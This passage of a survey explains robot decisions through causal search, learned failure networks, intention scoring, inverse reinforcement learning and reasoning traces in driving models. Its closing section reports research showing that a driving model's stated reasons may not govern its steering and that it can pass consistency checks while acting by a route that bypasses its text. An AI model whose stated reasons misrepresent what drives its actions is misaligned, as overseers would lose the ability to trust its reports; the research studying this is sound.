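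The graph also needs facts about the world that the tree does not contain, so a designer has to list which variables each condition or action reads, which ones it can change, and how variables outside the tree affect each other. Here the designer would note that driving lowers the battery level and charging raises it. A variable that changes during a tick appears in the graph more than once, for example as "battery before the drive" and "battery after the drive", which keeps the graph free of loops.

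The program's answers depend on this list. If the designer forgot to list that driving drains the battery, the program could still report that the battery was low, but it could not trace the low battery to the decision to set off without charging.

### Why the robot abandoned its delivery

While it runs, the robot stores snapshots in what Love and colleagues call an episodic memory. The snapshots record every change to a state variable, the result of every node that ran and any action the node chose. To answer a question, the program replays the snapshots up to the moment being asked about, so that each variable in the graph has the value it had then.

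The nurse's question becomes a fact, "drive on did not run", and a foil, "drive on ran". The search for an answer has three steps:

1. Keep only the variables that could have affected whether "drive on" ran.
2. Set one of them to each of its other possible values, recompute everything downstream and check whether the foil comes true.
3. If no single change works, try pairs, then larger groups, up to a fixed limit.

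The search returns every answer that requires changing the fewest variables. Continuous values such as the battery level must first be divided into intervals. If the battery is set to 20% or more, the low-battery branch fails, the top-up branch fails because the robot is not in its dock, and "drive on" runs. The nurse gets the explanation "I went to charge because my battery was at 15%. At 20% or more, I would have driven on." The search measures the size of a change by the number of variables changed, so raising the battery to 100% counts the same as raising it to 20%. It also returns true but useless answers, such as "because the low-battery check succeeded".

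The nurse now asks why the battery was so low. For simplicity, suppose the tree ticked once in the dock and once in the corridor. The battery level at the start of the corridor tick is the level at the end of the dock tick, so the program loads the dock snapshot and searches again. If the order had not been urgent, the robot would have charged to 80%. If it had started at 40% or more, it would still have had at least 20% in the corridor. The near cause of the abandoned delivery is therefore the low battery, and the earlier cause is that the robot skipped charging because the order was urgent.

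Real behaviour trees tick far more often than this. Each follow-up question goes back one tick, so an investigator might have to ask hundreds of questions to get back to the dock.

The same model can predict the robot's behaviour. One sets new values and reads off which branch runs.

| Place | Battery | Order | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 25% | Urgent or not | Drives on |
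| Corridor | 15% | Urgent or not | Abandons the delivery and charges |
| Dock | 35% | Not urgent | Charges to 80% |
| Dock | 60% | Not urgent | Sets off |
| Dock | 15% | Urgent | Charges |

The nurse could work out both corridor rows from the answer about the battery, but not the fourth row, because neither answer mentions the 50% threshold. She might expect the robot to charge before any routine delivery.

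### Recovering a known cause

Love and colleagues tested whether the search finds a cause they had introduced. They ran a tree from a starting state, changed one variable in that state and ran it again. If the robot's behaviour changed, they asked about the first difference and checked whether the answers included the changed variable.

The simulations used 450 random combinations of a tree and a model of its surroundings. The trees had two, four or eight conditions and actions, and the surroundings had up to twelve true-or-false variables. The behaviour changed in 687 of 1,800 comparisons, and the search found the changed variable every time. No answer took longer than 0.37 seconds.

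Love and colleagues also built a larger simulation, in which a robot leads a memory exercise by showing a sequence of symbols that a simulated user tries to repeat. The tree has 33 nodes, the state has 26 variables, and the resulting causal graph has 177 variables and 406 arrows. A typical answer would be that the robot ended the exercise because the user's frustration was 0.8, and that it would have repeated the sequence if frustration had been 0.7 or lower. They compared a typical user with users who were highly frustrated or had no attention, memory or reactivity. Behaviour changed in 196 of 200 runs, and the search again found the cause in all 196, taking half a second on average.

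A perfect score is unsurprising because the programs are deterministic. Undoing the planted change restores the original behaviour, and a search that tries every single change will normally try that one. A lower score would have meant a bug or a missing arrow in the causal model. The causal knowledge given to the search also matched the rules of the simulation, which a hospital could not count on. The test therefore shows that the answers are faithful to the model, but not that the model describes the real world correctly.

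The score also doesn't reflect how many other answers the search returns with the right one. In the memory exercise, it returned about ten answers on average and as many as 37. Miller found that people select one or two causes, but Love and colleagues leave that selection to future work.

Earlier methods for behaviour trees cover fewer questions. Zhao Han and colleagues explain the current action by naming a node above it in the tree, which would give the nurse something like "because I am handling a low battery". Their method is not designed to explain why something did not happen. Language models accept any question, so Love and colleagues gave two of them the tree, the causal knowledge and the full memory of the exercise, and asked for either one reason or several.

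| Method | Found the planted cause | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Causal search | 100% | 0.5 s |
| phi4, one reason | 6% | 2.3 s |
| phi4, several reasons | 20% | 4.3 s |
| deepseek-r1:32b, one reason | 45% | 14.3 s |
| deepseek-r1:32b, several reasons | 53% | 23.8 s |

When asked for one reason, phi4 cited variables that did not exist, such as "SequenceEffectiveness", in 188 of 190 explanations. Both models are small enough to run on one graphics card, and each got a single long prompt. Larger models, or several models dividing the work, might do much better, but they would still lack the search's built-in guarantee.

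### A test on a physical robot

*HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) adapted the causal search for a TIAGo robot that helps in the home. The causal model covers only one of the robot's five modules, which asks people for help. Other programs explain navigation, planning, speech and pizza recommendations, and a selector chooses which program answers.

The researchers deliberately caused 20 kinds of situation, for instance by putting obstacles in the robot's way, so they knew the true cause of each. With three versions of each task and three ways of asking, this gave 180 explanations per method. Three of the researchers judged the explanations without knowing which method had produced them. They counted an explanation as accurate if it contained the true cause and nothing false.

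HEXAR was accurate in 93% of cases. A single language model given all the logs was accurate in 66%, and a version that ran every explainer and merged the answers was accurate in 67%. The single model did particularly badly on requests for help, where HEXAR used the causal search. Merging often added false causes. For example, when the robot had not moved because it was plugged into its charger, the merged answer correctly included the charger but also included a planning mistake that the robot had not made.

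This is better evidence about the world than the simulations provide, because the researchers compared the answers with faults they had caused themselves. But it comes from one robot in one flat, with phi4 as the only language model, and no user had to do anything with the explanations. In their overview *Causal Explanations for Robot Decisions and Beliefs* (2026), Love, Andriella and Alenyà still list as future work a study in which people question a robot at length.

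They also list the problem of mistaken beliefs, which the ShopWorld robot also has. If the hospital robot's gauge shows 15% when the battery is at 60%, "my gauge showed 15%" is a better answer than "my battery was at 15%", because a technician can tell from it what to repair.

### Learning why a task failed

Behaviour trees say little about why a cube falls off a tower. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, learn such causes from simulation, in the form of a Bayesian network. This is a causal graph in which each variable has a probability for every combination of its direct causes, so that

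P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ P(Xᵢ | direct causes of Xᵢ).

Researchers simulated 20,000 attempts to drop one 5 cm cube onto another, choosing the height, the sideways offsets and the colours at random. Randomising these choices rules out a hidden factor that influences both the position and the outcome. The learned network had arrows to success from the height and the offsets but none from the colours. In another task, dropping a ball into a container, the algorithm could not determine the direction of four arrows, so the researchers set them by hand.

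After a failure, the program searches outwards from the failed settings, one interval at a time, until it reaches settings with a predicted success rate above 80%. In one example, the cube was 1.5 cm off centre and fell from 5 cm, for which the network predicted 58% success. The network predicted 91% for a drop one interval lower, so the explanation was "The upper cube was stacked too high." Moving the cube towards the centre would also have raised the prediction above 80%, but the explanation left out the offset only because the search reached the lower height first.

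Marfil and colleagues put these networks on the "doing" rung of the ladder of causation. The 91% applies to drops from that height in general, not to what would have happened to this particular cube, which may have twisted as the gripper opened. A true counterfactual would require inferring such hidden factors first. *WhatIf* (2026) infers the hidden physics of a scene before comparing actions, but uses the comparison to choose plans, not to explain them.

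Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro tested whether the network carried over to reality by having two robots drop real cubes, 180 times each. On a scale based on the average difference between predicted and real success rates, the match was 71% for the TIAGo and 69% for a UR3 arm. For the ball it was 72%. These figures do not measure how often an explanation named the right cause. The match was worst for high drops, because real cubes began to fall at drop heights of around 2 to 3.5 cm, lower than in the simulation. The example recommended an interval of 3.2 to 4.5 cm, so a real robot that followed the advice might well have failed again.

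### Predicting and preventing the next failure

The same network can check an action before the robot carries it out. In *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022), the program predicts the chance of success and, if it is too low, moves the cube to the nearest settings that should work. In 40,000 new simulated drops of one cube, this cut failures from 74% to 1.9%. The network also wrongly predicted failure for 42% of the drops that would have succeeded.

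Towers of four cubes are harder because an early mistake may not topple the tower until later. A network that represented all three drops in one graph, trained on 800,000 simulated towers, cut failures from 81% to 20%. A network trained only on the first drop, with a twentieth of the data, cut them to 18% when the program applied it to each drop in turn.

The large network's advantage is in explanation. In one test on the real robot, each cube sat slightly further to the right than the one below. Each drop looked fine by itself, but the tower fell at the third cube in all three trials. The large network identified the first cube's position as the cause, while the small network found nothing to correct. When the first cube was moved left and the other offsets were left unchanged, the tower stood in all three trials. This test intervened directly on the cause given in the explanation, but the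 real-robot tests cover only two such examples, with twelve trials in all.

The large network is a weak predictor. It predicted that 97.9% of the towers would fall, including nine in ten of those that stood. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for always predicting a fall. Its corrections still prevent most failures, probably because moving a cube towards the centre helps almost any tower. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro compared these corrections only with no correction, so the low failure rate is little evidence that the network identified the cause of each fall.

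Later work also uses diagnosis mainly to choose a better action. *Robot Pouring* (2025) looks for causes of spilled liquid and for settings that would avoid the spill. Vasantakumaar, Schierenbeck and Beetz (2026), in *Interventional Causal Circuits for Safe Robot Action Testing and Failure Recovery*, diagnose plans that a safety check has rejected. In their simulation, a PR2 robot carries a milk carton from a counter to a table. Diagnosis reduced failed attempts by 10.3% when the robot's planning model was good and by 37% when they deliberately degraded the model. For each rejected plan, the system also reports the main cause and a better range of values.

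The program learns from 1,742 successful runs and attributes a failure to the setting whose value is least typical of them. This can misidentify the cause, because an unusual value may be harmless and a common value may cause the failure in a particular room. The drop in failed attempts shows that the recommended values help on average, but it does not show that the program identified the actual cause.

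### Where the purpose comes from

None of these models identifies the purpose of the robot's action. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro give their program a list of successful outcomes, so "too high" presupposes that someone wanted the cube to stay on top. The hospital robot's tree contains a threshold and a drive to the charger, but it doesn't include a reason for charging.

Designers can make some purposes readable from a tree's structure. Petter Ögren and Jens Alfredson explain trees in which each branch makes sure that a condition is true. In that form, the low-battery branch would first check whether the battery is at 20% or more and charge only if it is not. A program can then report that the robot is charging in order to reach 20%. It still can't report whether the hospital wants the battery kept at that level to keep stranded robots out of the corridors or to make the batteries last longer.

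Even the purpose that can be read from the hospital robot's tree belongs mostly to the designer. If the charger were broken, the robot would still drive to it, because nothing in the tree checks whether charging works. In Wright's terms, the robot drives there because charging tends to fill the battery, but only in the sense that a designer knew this and built the branch accordingly. A nurse who is told that the robot is going there "to recharge" might wrongly expect it to look for another charger if that one is broken.

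Another approach makes goals part of the causal model. *Explaining Agent Behaviour via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Rostamigiv and Khan, 2023) represents an agent's knowledge and prioritised goals in logic, so that an intention can be an effect with its own causes. In the paper's example, a rescue drone takes an unusual route. The flight explains why the drone passed a certain place, the intention to visit that place explains the flight, and a request from the controller, which had warned of a storm on the usual route, explains the intention. This joins purpose and cause in one chain, at least for drones that adopt every request and for actions whose results are certain. However, the method relies on a separate module to infer the intention from the flight, and the paper treats that module as a black box.

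## Inferring objectives from observed behaviour

Rostamigiv and Khan left it to a separate module to infer a drone's intention from its flight. Most learned robots need a similar inference, because training produces millions of numbers that turn sensor readings into movements, none of them labelled as a goal. An outsider may have only a record of the situations the robot met and what it did in each. One way to infer an objective from this record is to count how often the robot achieves a particular outcome. Another is to work out which objective would explain its choices.

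### Scoring an intention

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, take the counting approach. They test it on Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and carry it to a service counter. Their program works in four steps:

1. It describes each moment by a few facts, such as what the cook is holding and whether the soup is ready. Moments with the same description form one node of a graph.
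2. It counts, over 1,500 recorded games, how often the cook takes each action a at each node s and which node s′ follows. This gives the transition frequencies P(s′, a | s).
3. It takes a hypothesis from a person about what the cook wants, called a desire d. A desire consists of a set of nodes and an action that fulfils it there. For serving soup, the nodes are those where the cook faces the counter with soup in hand, and the action is "interact".
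4. It computes the intention I(s), the probability that the cook, starting from s, will reach one of those nodes and take that action.

The last step adds up all the paths that lead to the desire:

I(s) = Σ P(path) × P(fulfilling action | last node of the path).

Suppose a cook carrying soup reaches the counter by the left aisle in 60% of cases, reaches it by the right aisle in 30%, and gets stuck in the rest. At the counter, it serves the soup 95% of the time. Its intention to serve is (0.6 + 0.3) × 0.95, or about 0.86.

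The user then sets a threshold, often 0.5, and the program attributes an intention only if its value is above that threshold. The program can answer what the cook intends, how it will carry out that intention and why it takes a particular action. In one recorded situation, the answer to "how?" was to take the soup from the pot, step right, step down and serve, with the intention's value rising from 0.82 to 0.89 to 1.0. To answer "why?", the program looks for an intention whose value the action tends to raise. If it finds none, it classes the action as unintentional.

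Two measures show how well this works for a given cook: how much of the time the program can attribute any intention to it, and the probability that the cook fulfils an attributed intention. One trained cook scored 77% on the first and 91% on the second. In another kitchen, the program could attribute intentions to the cooks that served the soup only about 15% of the time, because they mostly seemed to be idle. A cook that pressed buttons at random also scored high on the second measure, because the program attributed intentions to it less than 0.1% of the time, only in the few positions where random presses soon fulfil some desire by luck.

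The program only tests desires it is given. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues chose this because a search for regularities might find accidental ones, and would leave the user to guess why anyone would want what it found. They also leave out true counterfactuals, because those require more than frequencies.

### Recorded drives in city traffic

In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 830 short drives from nuScenes, a public collection of city driving data. They described each moment by eleven facts, including the car's speed, its position in the lane and whether pedestrians were ahead. Their list of desires had safe entries, such as keeping the lane or letting a pedestrian cross, and unsafe ones, such as ignoring a stop sign.

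With a threshold of 0.5, the program could attribute an intention to the car 75.7% of the time, and it estimated a 92.0% probability that the car would fulfil that intention. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. The most common intention by far was keeping the lane, which is easy to guess without the method. The program also calculated the 92.0% from the same graph it used to attribute the intentions, so the figure doesn't measure how well the method predicts new drives.

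The rarer intentions are more informative. The program attributed an intention to let someone cross at a crosswalk 1.0% of the time, with an 83.6% chance of fulfilment. Montese and colleagues suggest that when the intention was not fulfilled, the car may have steered round the pedestrian, or the "pedestrian" may have been a police officer directing traffic. The program attributed an intention to ignore a stop sign 3.2% of the time, but the definition covers any car moving near a stop sign without braking, which might include one that has just stopped and is pulling away. At night, the program never attributed an intention to stop at a stop sign or to ignore one. The car's cameras may have missed the signs, or the night drives may have been in areas without any.

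In one scene, the car was moving into the middle-left lane when another vehicle cut in from the far left without signalling. The car braked almost to a standstill. At that moment, the program attributed to the car an intention to change lanes to the right, with a score of 0.59. The best action for that intention would have been to accelerate to the right. The program's explanation for the braking, however, was that it furthered a lane change to the left, because it had a 0.2 probability of raising the score for that intention by 0.008.

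Anyone watching would have said that the car braked to avoid a crash. The program could not give that answer because avoiding a crash was not on the list of desires. The map of the same scene was also missing part of a lane divider, so the car's intention to move left appeared later than the manoeuvre itself.

### Choice and feasibility

Even when the list of desires includes the right one, an intention score combines how often the robot pursues that desire with how often it succeeds when it does. Suppose two robots should return to their docks to charge, and each gets one attempt. Robot A heads for its dock 80% of the time and gets through on 90% of those attempts. Robot B always heads for its dock but gets through only 72% of the time because its corridor is often blocked. Both score 0.72, since 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.0 × 0.72.

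Once maintenance staff clear the routes, A would reach its dock 80% of the time and B every time. Someone who knows only the score above would expect both robots to improve equally.

Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, proposes to separate the two factors with a "potential intention", the highest intention score the robot could reach if it chose every action to fulfil the desire. For A this is 0.90, the chance of getting through if it always tried, and for B it is 0.72. Dividing the actual score by the potential one isolates the effect of the robot's choices.

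| | Score | Potential intention | Score ÷ potential | Score once the route is clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Robot B | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A practical limit of this work in progress is that a graph built from recorded behaviour contains only the actions someone saw the robot take. If B never tried the other corridor, the graph can't show that that corridor would have been better, and the estimate of B's potential is too low.

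Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, had already defined a similar ratio, which they call the intention-quotient. It compares the probability P that the robot's policy reaches an outcome with the probabilities under the best and worst possible policies for reaching it:

ρ = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

If the worst policy never reaches the dock, the quotient is 0.80 for A and 1.00 for B. The denominator, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues call the scope of agency, measures how much influence the robot has. A robot on a conveyor belt that runs to the dock will arrive whatever it does. Its plain intention score would be 1.0, but its scope of agency is zero, so they would draw no conclusion about its intentions.

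The quotient was developed for analysing accidents. If a car hits a pedestrian, it measures how close the car's policy was to the one that makes a collision most likely. The comparison excludes absurd policies, such as stopping when nobody is near. A strict definition, which *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) restates, would require the car to maximise the probability of the outcome from every possible state. Real cars have imprecise sensors and may misjudge what others will do, so the quotient has an upper and a lower threshold, and values between them give no verdict.

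If the result is unclear, the program examines variations of the accident, for example with a slower car or a pedestrian who was visible earlier. Variations matter even when the result looks clear. The household robot whose sticking wheel always takes it left has a quotient of 1.00 for reaching a ball on the left, but this drops to zero when the ball is on the right. A high quotient in a single scene therefore can't establish a purpose in Wright's sense.

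The method of Cano Córdoba and colleagues works only with the car's policy and a full model of its surroundings, which a manufacturer may have but a bystander with a video does not.

### What a detour reveals about a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers which rewards would make a robot's observed choices the best ones. Engineers mostly use it to train robots. *Social robot navigation*, a review, describes robots that learn from experts' demonstrations how much weight to give to features such as crowd density and the speed of people nearby. When the aim is to explain a robot's behaviour, the method is used to infer the robot's own weights from that behaviour.

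Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, uses a taxi robot that delivers packages on a small grid. Each step costs 1, mud costs something extra, and passing a recharge station earns a reward. The total reward of a route is a weighted sum, w · μ, where μ counts how much of each feature the route contains and w holds the weights. If the robot plans optimally, the route it took must be worth at least as much as any alternative:

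w · (μ_taken − μ_alternative) ≥ 0.

Suppose the taxi takes a six-step detour with no mud instead of a direct route of four steps that crosses one mud square. Let m be the extra penalty for a mud square, measured in steps. If the taxi's route is optimal, then 6 ≤ 4 + m, so m ≥ 2. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) draws the same conclusion from a similar detour. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the term "behaviour equivalence class" for all the reward functions that make the observed route optimal.

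That set is large. Here are three members of it and what each implies when the way round gets longer.

| Objective | Two extra steps | Four extra steps | Six extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mud costs 3 | Goes round | Crosses | Crosses |
| Mud costs 5 | Goes round | Goes round | Crosses |
| Mud is forbidden | Goes round | Goes round | Goes round |

All three fit what the taxi has done so far. To find out whether it would accept four extra steps, an observer has to watch it face that choice. If it crosses the mud, m lies between 2 and 4. If it goes round, m is at least 4, and the next test is a detour of six extra steps. No number of detours can prove that mud is forbidden, but one crossing would show that it isn't. An observer can't distinguish a strict rule from a high penalty until the detour is longer than the penalty would justify. This distinction matters a great deal when the rule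 protects people's safety.

The single detour still supports some new predictions. If the taxi meets two mud squares in a row and the way round takes four extra steps, crossing is at least as bad as 2 × 2 = 4 extra steps, so going round is at least as good. Someone told only that "the taxi went round the mud" could not work that out. "Each mud square is at least as bad as two extra steps" is therefore a useful explanation, and it is more accurate than giving an exact figure, which the detour does not establish.

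The inference also depends on which features the observer considers. Suppose the detour passed a recharge station worth r. The detour then costs 6 − r, and the taxi's choice implies only m + r ≥ 2. Perhaps the taxi dislikes mud, or it doesn't mind mud and wanted to pass the station. These explanations predict different behaviour at the next patch of mud with no station nearby.

*Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (2019) states the general result that several reward functions make the same policy optimal. Some of the differences between them are harmless. For example, multiplying every reward by ten would not change what the taxi does. A reward of zero everywhere, however, makes every policy optimal, so it explains nothing. Researchers usually exclude such solutions with an extra criterion, but the criterion reflects their preference among the candidates and adds no evidence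 about the robot.

The behaviour of one of the Overcooked cooks may be a real case of two objectives fitting the same past actions. The cook worked with a partner who passed onions and plates over a shared counter. Late in one game, it stood beside the service counter with soup in hand and never served it. It kept turning and pressing "interact" at an onion on the shared counter. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suspect that it had learned to keep that counter clear, because an onion there blocks the plates it needs. In its training games, clearing the counter and serving soup had gone together, and it had apparently never held soup with an onion in the way.

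All these constraints depend on two assumptions, that the robot chose the best route by its own standards and that its map was correct. If the taxi's map wrongly showed a wall across the direct route, its detour is not evidence of how it weighs mud. *Social robot navigation* describes D-REX, which relaxes the first assumption. D-REX imitates imperfect demonstrations, adds increasing random noise to the imitation, and learns a reward function that scores the less noisy versions higher. The second assumption is harder to relax without access to the robot's map.

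Researchers who teach people a robot's policy by demonstrations use the same constraints to choose which demonstrations to show.

### Explaining a copy of the policy

A third approach replaces the learned policy with a simpler copy and explains the copy. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, copy the policy into a decision tree, a series of branching yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. They train the tree by letting it act and recording what the original policy would have done in the situations it reaches. This requires a robot that can be queried, so a record of past behaviour is not enough.

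For each action, the program extracts the questions on the path through the decision tree that led to it. It then gives a language model these questions, a description of the task and some examples, and asks for an explanation in plain English.

The test task is a simulated search and rescue in a building with 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble and a medic treats the victims. Some engineers explore every room before clearing anything, while others clear rubble as soon as they find it. An engineer walking east could be following either strategy. If the decision tree tests only which rooms are unexplored, the language model can infer that the engineer is exploring and ignoring the rubble it has already seen.

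A human expert checked 20 explanations by GPT-4 for each kind of situation. In ambiguous situations where the robots were exploring first, the explanations based on the tree named the right strategy in 90% of cases. GPT-4 was right in none of the cases when it received samples of the robot's behaviour instead of the tree's questions, or when it received neither. Its explanations rested on the assumption that a rescue robot would put rescuing first. A newer model might infer more from the samples, but no model can distinguish the two strategies using only a single ambiguous moment.

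The explanations were less accurate on details. For exploring robots on a longer trip, they were right about the strategy in 90% of cases but about the destination in only 25%. All types of explanation contained invented claims, though those based on the tree contained far fewer. People were poor at noticing these claims. In a study with 29 participants, the claims people marked as false bore no significant relation to the claims that were actually false. Participants also did not significantly prefer the explanations based on the tree to those based on samples. In interviews, some acknowledged that an explanation did not match the robot's strategy but said it could still be valid for another robot.

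Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict the robot's next action from its own explanation. When the explanations were based on the tree, the predictions were usually at least 80% accurate. Accuracy fell to 40% when a robot that prioritised rescuing was about to reach its current goal, because the tree's questions covered the present decision but not what came next.

One robot ignored victims and rubble and followed a fixed route. Explanations based on the tree identified this behaviour 80% of the time but led to a correct prediction only 40% of the time. Those based on samples identified it 5% of the time, yet at least 60% of the predictions were correct. GPT-4 based these correct predictions on the robot's movement north and south and its inability to go further north from the top row, without identifying why it moved that way.

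An explanation of this kind can fail because the copy may differ from the policy or the text may differ from the copy. The first failure is easy to test by having the copy perform the task. A policy graph can also act as a copy, by choosing each action as often as the graph shows the original choosing it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried this with a cook that scored 108 points on average. A copy whose graph included only what the cook held, the state of the pots and where things were scored nothing. Adding the partner's position raised the copy's score to roughly that of the original. The intention figures for the two graphs hardly differed, so someone who looked only at those figures would not have noticed that one graph left out information the cook relied on.

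### Is a purpose that predicts well real?

Zhang and colleagues concede that such explanations may not describe the robot's actual decision process. They reply that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, and that people explain pets and each other in the same way. This is close to Dennett's "intentional stance", in which an observer treats a system as an agent with beliefs and goals, works out what such an agent would do, and keeps the description as long as the predictions hold. Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, note that such a description can be appropriate even if physical forces completely determine what the system does. On this view, a purpose that predicts the robot's behaviour well is real enough, whether or not the robot explicitly represents it.

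Arnold and colleagues disagree. They accept that predicting a robot may matter more than explaining it for some joint tasks. But they argue that people then still lack an explanation, and that calling the prediction another kind of explainability only hides this. A purpose ascribed to a system does not explain what the system did if nothing in the system corresponds to it.

Dennett's supporters have a good reply for learned robots. A trained network contains no line "find the ball", so if purposes required a readable counterpart in the network, the robot would have none. People explain that a colleague went to the kitchen for coffee without locating the wish in the colleague's brain. Moreover, if the robot follows the ball wherever the parent moves it, something inside the robot must register the ball's position and use it to steer. If ascribing a purpose still predicts the robot's behaviour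 under such interventions, the purpose has an internal counterpart, even if it is spread over thousands of unlabelled numbers.

The best counterargument is that a purpose's record of successful predictions usually comes only from familiar conditions, while people most want an explanation when something unfamiliar has happened. The intentional stance also assumes that the system acts sensibly, so it does little to explain a fault. Dennett would then switch to describing the system's design or physical makeup, which amounts to looking inside.

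The random cook counts against the simplest version of the stance. In a few positions, "it intends to serve soup" predicts the cook well, though the cook chooses its actions at random. A defender can answer that "it presses buttons at random" predicts the cook just as well in those positions and much better everywhere else. A similar answer applies to the fixed-route robot. Its next step was predictable, but any purpose ascribed to it would have failed to predict its behaviour as soon as someone put a victim in its way. Both answers require an ascribed purpose to predict well under changed conditions, not just in the cases observed so far.

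By that higher standard, the taxi's two possible penalties for mud, 3 and 5, are different purposes, because they lead to different behaviour at a four-step detour. If the taxi's program stores the penalty, its value is fixed before anyone has watched the taxi make that choice, and an engineer could look it up. This favours Arnold and colleagues. But a taxi controlled by a trained network may store no such number. It might cross the mud when approaching from the left and go round it when approaching from the right. No single penalty would then describe its behaviour, so ascribing one would neither predict nor explain what the taxi does.

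A description can predict robot A's behaviour well without identifying its cause. "It wants to reach its dock, but only 80% of the time" predicts A's arrivals well both before and after the route is cleared. But a technician can't tell from this description whether A skips charging because it sometimes gives priority to another job or because its planner crashes on one trip in five. A might need a change to its objectives in the first case, and it needs a repair in the second.

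An ascribed purpose that has held up under changed conditions is probably good enough for someone who only has to share a corridor with the robot, provided its range is stated, as in "mud costs at least two steps". Someone who has to repair the robot or assign responsibility for an accident needs the counterpart that Arnold and colleagues require.

Asking a robot what its objective is may not settle the question. Botelho and colleagues built a program that starts with no notion of its goals and learns them by observing its own behaviour. They point out that some systems could interpret themselves in terms of goals that do not shape their behaviour. Such a robot would be inferring its purpose from its behaviour, as an outside observer does, and a listener could easily mistake its account for a report of what caused that behaviour.

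## Intervention tests of the reasons a robot states

Botelho and colleagues' program must infer its goals from its past actions. Some newer robots state their reasons before they move, so those reasons could have helped produce the action. These robots run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. Many such models first write a reasoning trace, a short text describing the scene and the planned action. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) quotes one from Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving model: "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane."

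The car's stated reason gives a cause, the bin, and implies a purpose, keeping clear of the bin. A passenger could infer that the car would have stayed in the middle of its lane if the bin had been on the pavement. But the stated reason may have had no effect on the steering, because the model has the camera images as well as the text when it plans its path and may steer by the images alone.

### How a driving model learns to give reasons

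NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an earlier version of the model. That version takes images from two front cameras and a record of the car's recent movements, and writes a trace of about 40 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A decoder then uses the images and the trace to plan the car's path for the next six seconds. The whole computation takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write the trace.

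The model learned to write traces from "chain of causation" labels, which link a human driver's decision to its causes. Annotators produced them from recorded drives in four steps:

1. Pick a decisive moment, usually half a second before the driver changed speed or position.
2. Watch only the two seconds before that moment, and list what could have influenced the driver, such as lights, signs, other vehicles or the shape of the road.
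3. Watch the next six seconds, and choose at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list.
4. Write a short text that links the decision to causes from the list made in step 2.

Step 2 keeps annotators from citing events that happened after the driver decided. The fixed list excludes vague decisions such as being cautious. Annotators must also favour the immediate cause, so if the car in front has stopped at a red light, they cite that car and not the light. Language models labelled most of the 700,000 clips using the same procedure.

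The annotators could not ask the drivers for their reasons, so each label is an after-the-fact explanation of someone else's driving. A model that imitates the labels learns to write what an onlooker would write. It also learns from the recordings to steer as the driver did, but this training does not make its steering depend on what it writes. After this stage, the model sometimes wrote that it would stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but it stopped and never started moving again.

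The researchers therefore added reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and a reward strengthens the better ones. For the quality of the reasons, another model graded each trace from 0 to 5 against the reference label. For agreement, a program translated the planned path into simple movements such as "steer left" and compared them with the movements announced in the trace. The model earned 1 if both speed and steering matched, and 0 otherwise. For safety, it lost reward for unsafe paths. A small version of the model gave these results:

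| Rewards used | Quality of reasons (0–5) | Agreement with path | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Quality | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Quality and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| Quality, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

When only quality was rewarded, the reasons improved but matched the driving less well. The agreement reward corrected this mismatch and also brought the path closer to the human driver's. However, it compares only movements. "Slow down for the pedestrian" and "slow down for the red light" earn the same agreement reward if the car slows down, so the reward does not teach the model to slow down because of the thing it cites.

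### Performance, agreement and cause

A trace may improve a robot's performance, match its action, or cause that action, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Alpamayo-R1 performed better with traces. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, it left the road 11% of the time, compared with 17% for a version trained on the same clips without traces. But learning to write about traffic cones may improve the network's detection of cones, which would help even if someone deleted the text before the decoder could use it. *WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gains on roads with construction work. Training on traces reduced path error by 9.0%, and a reward solely for agreement between the announced steering and the path reduced it by another 3.0%.

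In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between better driving and better reasons by comparing Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. An annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning traces differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene, and the researchers recorded which version planned a path closer to the human driver's. Reinforcement learning often improved the path even where the trace had stayed the same or become worse. The car's sideways position improved most reliably where the new trace was better, so there was probably some link, but 200 samples split into several groups are too few to show how strong it is.

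Agreement is necessary if the text is to explain the action. If a car writes "turn left" and then turns right, the meaning of the words did not govern its steering. But agreement is not sufficient, because the images can produce both the text and the action:

images → trace → action

images → action

An image of a pedestrian may cause the network to write "slow down for the pedestrian" and also cause the car to brake directly, without using the text. The text and the braking would then agree every time. Foutter and colleagues prove that a model that acts only through its trace will be consistent at every link, from the scene description through the justification and decision to the path. They point out that a model can also pass every consistency check while computing its action by a route that bypasses the text.

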